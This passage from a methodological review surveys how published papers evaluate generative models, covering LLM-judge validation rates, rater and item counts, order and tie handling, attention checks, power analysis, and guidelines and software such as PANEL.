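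The correction is valid only if the human sample is random. If the researcher sends raters only the easy pairs, or drops the pairs they disagree on, the measured bias will be wrong for the rest. Machine scores also can't make up for too few raters, because the human votes still vary from person to person.

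## How often published practice meets these standards

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed papers on natural language generation (NLG) and found that little more than a third of those using an LLM judge checked it against human judgements. Other researchers have audited papers on speech, images and video. Together, their audits show how often papers report the number of raters, but apparently nobody has counted how often papers explain how they handled ties.

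### Checks on LLM judges

Yang and colleagues collected 14,171 papers from four language-technology conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and kept 3,334 on tasks such as dialogue, translation and summarising. Three language models answered yes-or-no questions about each paper. The study took the majority answer, and a fourth model checked it. On 110 papers that people also read, the final answers matched the human ones 95% of the time on whether a paper used LLM judges and 90% of the time on whether it used human evaluation. Most errors were false positives, so the true rates may be slightly lower than the published ones.

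In 2025, 46% of the papers used an LLM judge and 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% explicitly compared the judge with people. That last figure is easy to misread because it is a share of all the year's papers, and more than half of them had no judge to check. Among papers with a judge, the share is 16/46, or about 35%. The same problem affects the totals for all six years:

| Papers counted | Number | Share that compared the judge with people |
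|---|---|---|
| All papers | 3,334 | 7.6% |
| Papers with an LLM judge | 679 | 37.4% |
| Papers with an LLM judge and human evaluation | 433 | 58.7% |

All three percentages are based on the same 254 papers. The abstract uses the first, "fewer than 8%", but only the second shows how often researchers check their judges.

It is also approximate, because readers do not always agree on what counts as a check; two people reading the same paper agreed 76% of the time. In a sample of 90 papers, the published agreement figures imply that the language model wrongly credited 6 of 72 papers with a check and missed a check in 4 of the other 18. If those error rates held for all 433 papers with both kinds of evaluation, the true total would be about 273, or 40% of the papers with a judge.

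Some of the unchecked judges may be defensible. Of the 679 papers, 246 had no human evaluation, but their authors may have chosen a judge that others had already tested on a similar task, which the checklist proposed by Yang and colleagues allows. The 179 papers that used both people and a judge but did not compare their results are harder to excuse. In 76% of these papers (about 137), people and the judge had assessed at least one of the same qualities, so the comparison would probably have taken little extra work.

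The survey records whether authors made a comparison, how they made it, and what they found, but not how many people or items they used. A check as imprecise as the one in *PanicToCalm* (76% to 94%) or *RWGBench* (41% to 83%) would therefore count in full.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 studies that used LLM judges on clinical tasks. Thirteen involved no human experts. Among the other 36, the median panel had three experts, and 21 studies had four or fewer. By contrast, HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, involved 262 physicians.

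Only three of the 49 studies (6%) tested for position bias. However, only seven studies had the judge compare two outputs, and a judge that scores one output at a time has no first or second position to favour. If all three tests were in those seven studies, the rate among those seven is 43%. No study tested whether the judge's scores stayed stable over time.

### Raters, items and statistical power

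Human evaluations without an LLM judge are often just as small. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long-form text. They looked for 20 details that another researcher would need, and counted any mention, however brief. The median paper mentioned seven.

Eighty-five percent of papers reported the number of items judged, and 77% reported the number of raters. The medians were 170 items and three raters. About 10% of papers gave a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval, and none used a power analysis to choose the sample size.

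Suppose three raters each compare two models on the same 170 prompts. With the variation between prompts and raters assumed earlier, the standard error of the win rate is

√(0.10/170 + 0.01/3 + 0.14/510) = 0.065.

The study would have 90% power only if the better model's true win rate were about 71%. Many real differences are much smaller, and nearly a fifth of the well-sampled Arena pairs that Lee examined had win rates of 60% or less. Most of the uncertainty comes from having three raters, so adding prompts would hardly help. (Only 22% of the papers used pairwise comparison, so this calculation illustrates the scale of the problem and does not describe a typical paper.)

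Auditors in other fields have counted some of the same details:

| Papers with human evaluation | Number of raters given | Number of items given | Agreement between raters given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 2019–2023 (173) | 83% | Not counted | 34% |
| Long-form text, 2024–2025 (284) | 77% | 85% | 46% |
| Speech, 2022 (80) | About two-thirds | 72.5% | Not counted |
| Images, 2017–2022 (20) | Not counted | 90% | None |
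| Video, 2016–2024 (45) | Not counted | Not counted | 4% |

The first row comes from *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (Bojic, Chen and colleagues, 2023), and the text-to-speech (TTS) figures come from *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS* (Chiang, Huang and Lee, 2023). The two text audits covered different tasks and used different coding rules, so the rise from 34% to 46% may not be a real improvement.

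The oldest figures are for image generation. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on generating images from text and found human evaluation in 20. Eighteen of these reported the number of images judged, but only four reported how many ratings each image received. Without that number, readers can't tell whether each image got one rating or ten, which can give very different standard errors.

Newer figures for images are hard to find, but *It Takes Two to Tango* (2025) gives prominent examples of missing details. The 2022 paper behind the image generator Stable Diffusion refers to another team's protocol, in which 50 people each compared 50 pairs, but does not report its own number of raters or comparisons per rater.

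Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) reviewed 89 papers on video generation in *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* and found that 44 used only automatic metrics. In the other 45, authors mostly recruited raters themselves, and eight papers described training them. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) repeats the criticism that many video studies do not report the number of raters, their training or any quality control, but it bases this on earlier surveys, not a new count.

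These percentages depend heavily on how strict the auditor is. In *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2023), a description had to include seven details, including the raters' background, their payment and the rating scale. Only one of 68 papers passed. If Mei and colleagues had required all 20 of their details, no paper would have passed, although they point out that not every detail applies to every study.

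### Order, ties and attention

The only count here for order effects comes from Bojic and colleagues, who found that 24 of 173 papers (14%) described a way of reducing them. This includes practice trials and simple randomisation, so the share that described counterbalancing must be lower. They suggest that cost may explain the omission. It might in studies where each person has to rate many systems, but swapping the sides in half of the trials of a side-by-side comparison adds no cost.

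It would be fairly easy to count how published studies handle ties. Mei and colleagues have released their coded data, and about 60 of the papers they coded used pairwise comparison. Someone could reread those papers and record whether raters could declare a tie and whether the authors dropped, split or modelled the ties.

Published papers rarely mention attention checks. Of the long-form text papers, 6% mentioned filtering the responses, for instance by removing outliers or people who failed an attention check, and 22% mentioned a broader category of measures that included training and pilot studies. Of the 80 speech papers, 68 did not explain how the researchers selected qualified raters or handled invalid responses.

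Repeated trials seem to be rarer still. *SPHERE* (2025) covers 39 papers on systems that people use interactively, such as writing assistants. The studies that measured reliability almost always measured agreement between raters, and none asked the same person to repeat a judgment. Only five had more than 30 participants. This is only indirect evidence about side-by-side comparisons, which differ from evaluations of interactive systems.

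### Unreported details that change the ranking

To test whether unreported details affect results, Chiang, Huang and Lee had people rate the same 200 recordings under different conditions. The recordings came from three speech systems (FastSpeech2, Tacotron2 and VITS) and a human speaker.

Their first experiment varied who could take part. When any worker on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk could join, FastSpeech2 averaged 3.70 out of 5 and Tacotron2 3.62, too close to separate. The researchers then tested 90 workers with good records by asking them ten times to pick the more natural of two recordings, one human and one synthetic. Only 29 picked the human recording more than seven times. Those 29 reversed the order of the two systems, rating Tacotron2 clearly higher, at 3.51 to FastSpeech2's 3.17.

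The test screens out most inattentive workers, but it also screens out attentive people who cannot hear the difference or do not mind it. Whether to exclude them depends on the system's intended users, and readers can judge that choice only if the authors report it.

A second experiment varied the instructions. VITS led Tacotron2 by 0.78 points when raters judged distortion, but trailed it by 0.15 when the instructions also mentioned fluency and intonation. A different group of nine people rated all the recordings under each set of instructions. Differences between the groups may therefore explain some of the change, but a swing of nearly one point is probably too large for them to explain all of it. Two-thirds of the speech papers in the audit did not include their instructions to raters.

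### Failing to report and failing to do

An audit of papers measures what authors reported, which may differ from what they did. When Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) coded papers for *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, they explicitly assumed that no power analysis had been done if a paper's authors did not mention one.

Mei and colleagues found no mention of a power analysis in 284 papers, so the practice must be uncommon even if authors are very bad at reporting it. If more than about 10% of all authors had done a power analysis, and only one in ten of those had mentioned it, Mei and colleagues would still probably have found at least one mention.

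The assumption that an unreported control was not used is much weaker for side order. Evaluation software often shuffles the sides automatically, and authors may not think this worth mentioning. If only half of the studies that controlled for order effects reported doing so, the true rate would be 28% instead of 14%. Every human evaluation has raters, however, so leaving out their number can only be a failure to report.

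Failing to report how well a learned scorer agrees with people is a more worrying omission. Researchers may be tempted to leave out the result when agreement is poor, so the published checks may make scorers look better than they are.

Reporting can also overstate what researchers did. A paper with one easy attention check gets the same credit as one with ten well-chosen checks, and a paper can report a random order without saying whether each model appeared equally often on each side.

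Released data would settle many of these questions. If each row lists the rater, the prompt, the side each model appeared on and the rater's response, readers can calculate side bias, the share of ties and agreement between raters without relying on the paper's description. Releasing this data is also uncommon. In the style-transfer audit, authors had published their human evaluation results for five of 68 papers.

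### Compliance by standard

The table gives the most relevant rate for each standard. All the rates except the last describe what authors reported about human evaluation.

| Standard | Measured rate | Source and coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Counterbalanced order | At most 14% | Bojic and colleagues: text papers that describe any remedy for order effects |
| Tie policy stated | No known count | |
| Catch trials | About 6% | Mei and colleagues: long-form text papers with any filtering of responses |
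| Repeat trials | None of 39 | *SPHERE*: interactive systems only |
| Power analysis | None of 284 | Mei and colleagues: long-form text |
| Number of raters reported | 77% | Mei and colleagues: about two-thirds in the speech audit |
| Number of items reported | 85% | Mei and colleagues: 72.5% in the speech audit |
| Learned scorer validated | 37% | Yang and colleagues: text papers with an LLM judge |

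The number of items can differ from the number of prompts, since one prompt can produce several outputs. Reporting the number of items also doesn't show how the researchers chose them, and a hand-picked sample can favour one model however many raters judge it. *Better than Random* (2024) identifies 270 papers in which people judged only part of the test data. In up to 39% of these, the authors did not explain how they selected that part.

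Nearly all these figures come from research papers on text. They may not apply to evaluations inside AI companies, which often remain unpublished.

### Guidelines and software

Researchers already have plenty of advice on designing user studies. Bylinskii, Herman and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better User Studies in Computer Graphics and Vision*, trace the need for this advice to the spread of crowdsourcing. Just before that change, only 3 of the 103 papers at the 2008 SIGGRAPH graphics conference included human evaluation. Crowdsourcing then made it cheap to ask hundreds of strangers which image was better, and many researchers added such a survey at the end of a project without thinking much about its design.

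Bylinskii and colleagues' guidelines cover most of the safeguards in the table. Researchers should shuffle both the trial order and the models' positions, because participants who always see the new method on the right may work out which one it is. They should also hide check trials among the ordinary ones and publish their rules for excluding participants. Where answers are a matter of taste, they can repeat some trials to see whether participants answer consistently. Bylinskii and colleagues would rather researchers not run a study than run it carelessly.

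More specialised advice exists for sound. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) asks authors to report the number of listeners and the statistical test, and asks reviewers to consider whether there were enough listeners for the test to have adequate statistical power. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) recommends that authors state how they chose the prompts and how many outputs each system produced per prompt.

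Advice alone has not changed practice much. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) includes a question about statistical power in a list of questions, most of which researchers can answer before collecting data, yet Mei and colleagues found no power analysis in papers from 2024 and 2025. They note that authors fill in conference checklists themselves and that reviewers rarely check the answers.

A recommended protocol can also have gaps. Otani and colleagues responded to their survey's findings by proposing a standard procedure and a reporting template for image evaluation. *SCOOTER* criticizes this procedure for lacking attention checks and argues that publishing the eligibility requirements encourages people to misrepresent themselves to qualify.

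Software can make good practice the default. *PANEL* (Spanio, Poltronieri and Rocamora, 2026) describes a free platform that a laboratory installs on its own server to evaluate text, images, audio or video. The platform supports attention checks and flags people who finish implausibly fast or give the same rating throughout. For audio and video, it also records how long each person played a clip, so researchers can identify ratings from people who did not finish it. The built-in statistical tests account for repeated ratings by the same person, and researchers can export the questions, stimuli and conditions for others to inspect.

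PANEL also has a power calculator, which accepts either an expected effect or, less reliably, the results of a pilot.

The platform offers counterbalanced order when participants rate one item at a time. For side-by-side comparisons, Spanio and colleagues describe win rates and Bradley–Terry scores but do not explain how the software assigns items to sides or whether raters can declare a tie. A laboratory would need to check both before collecting votes.
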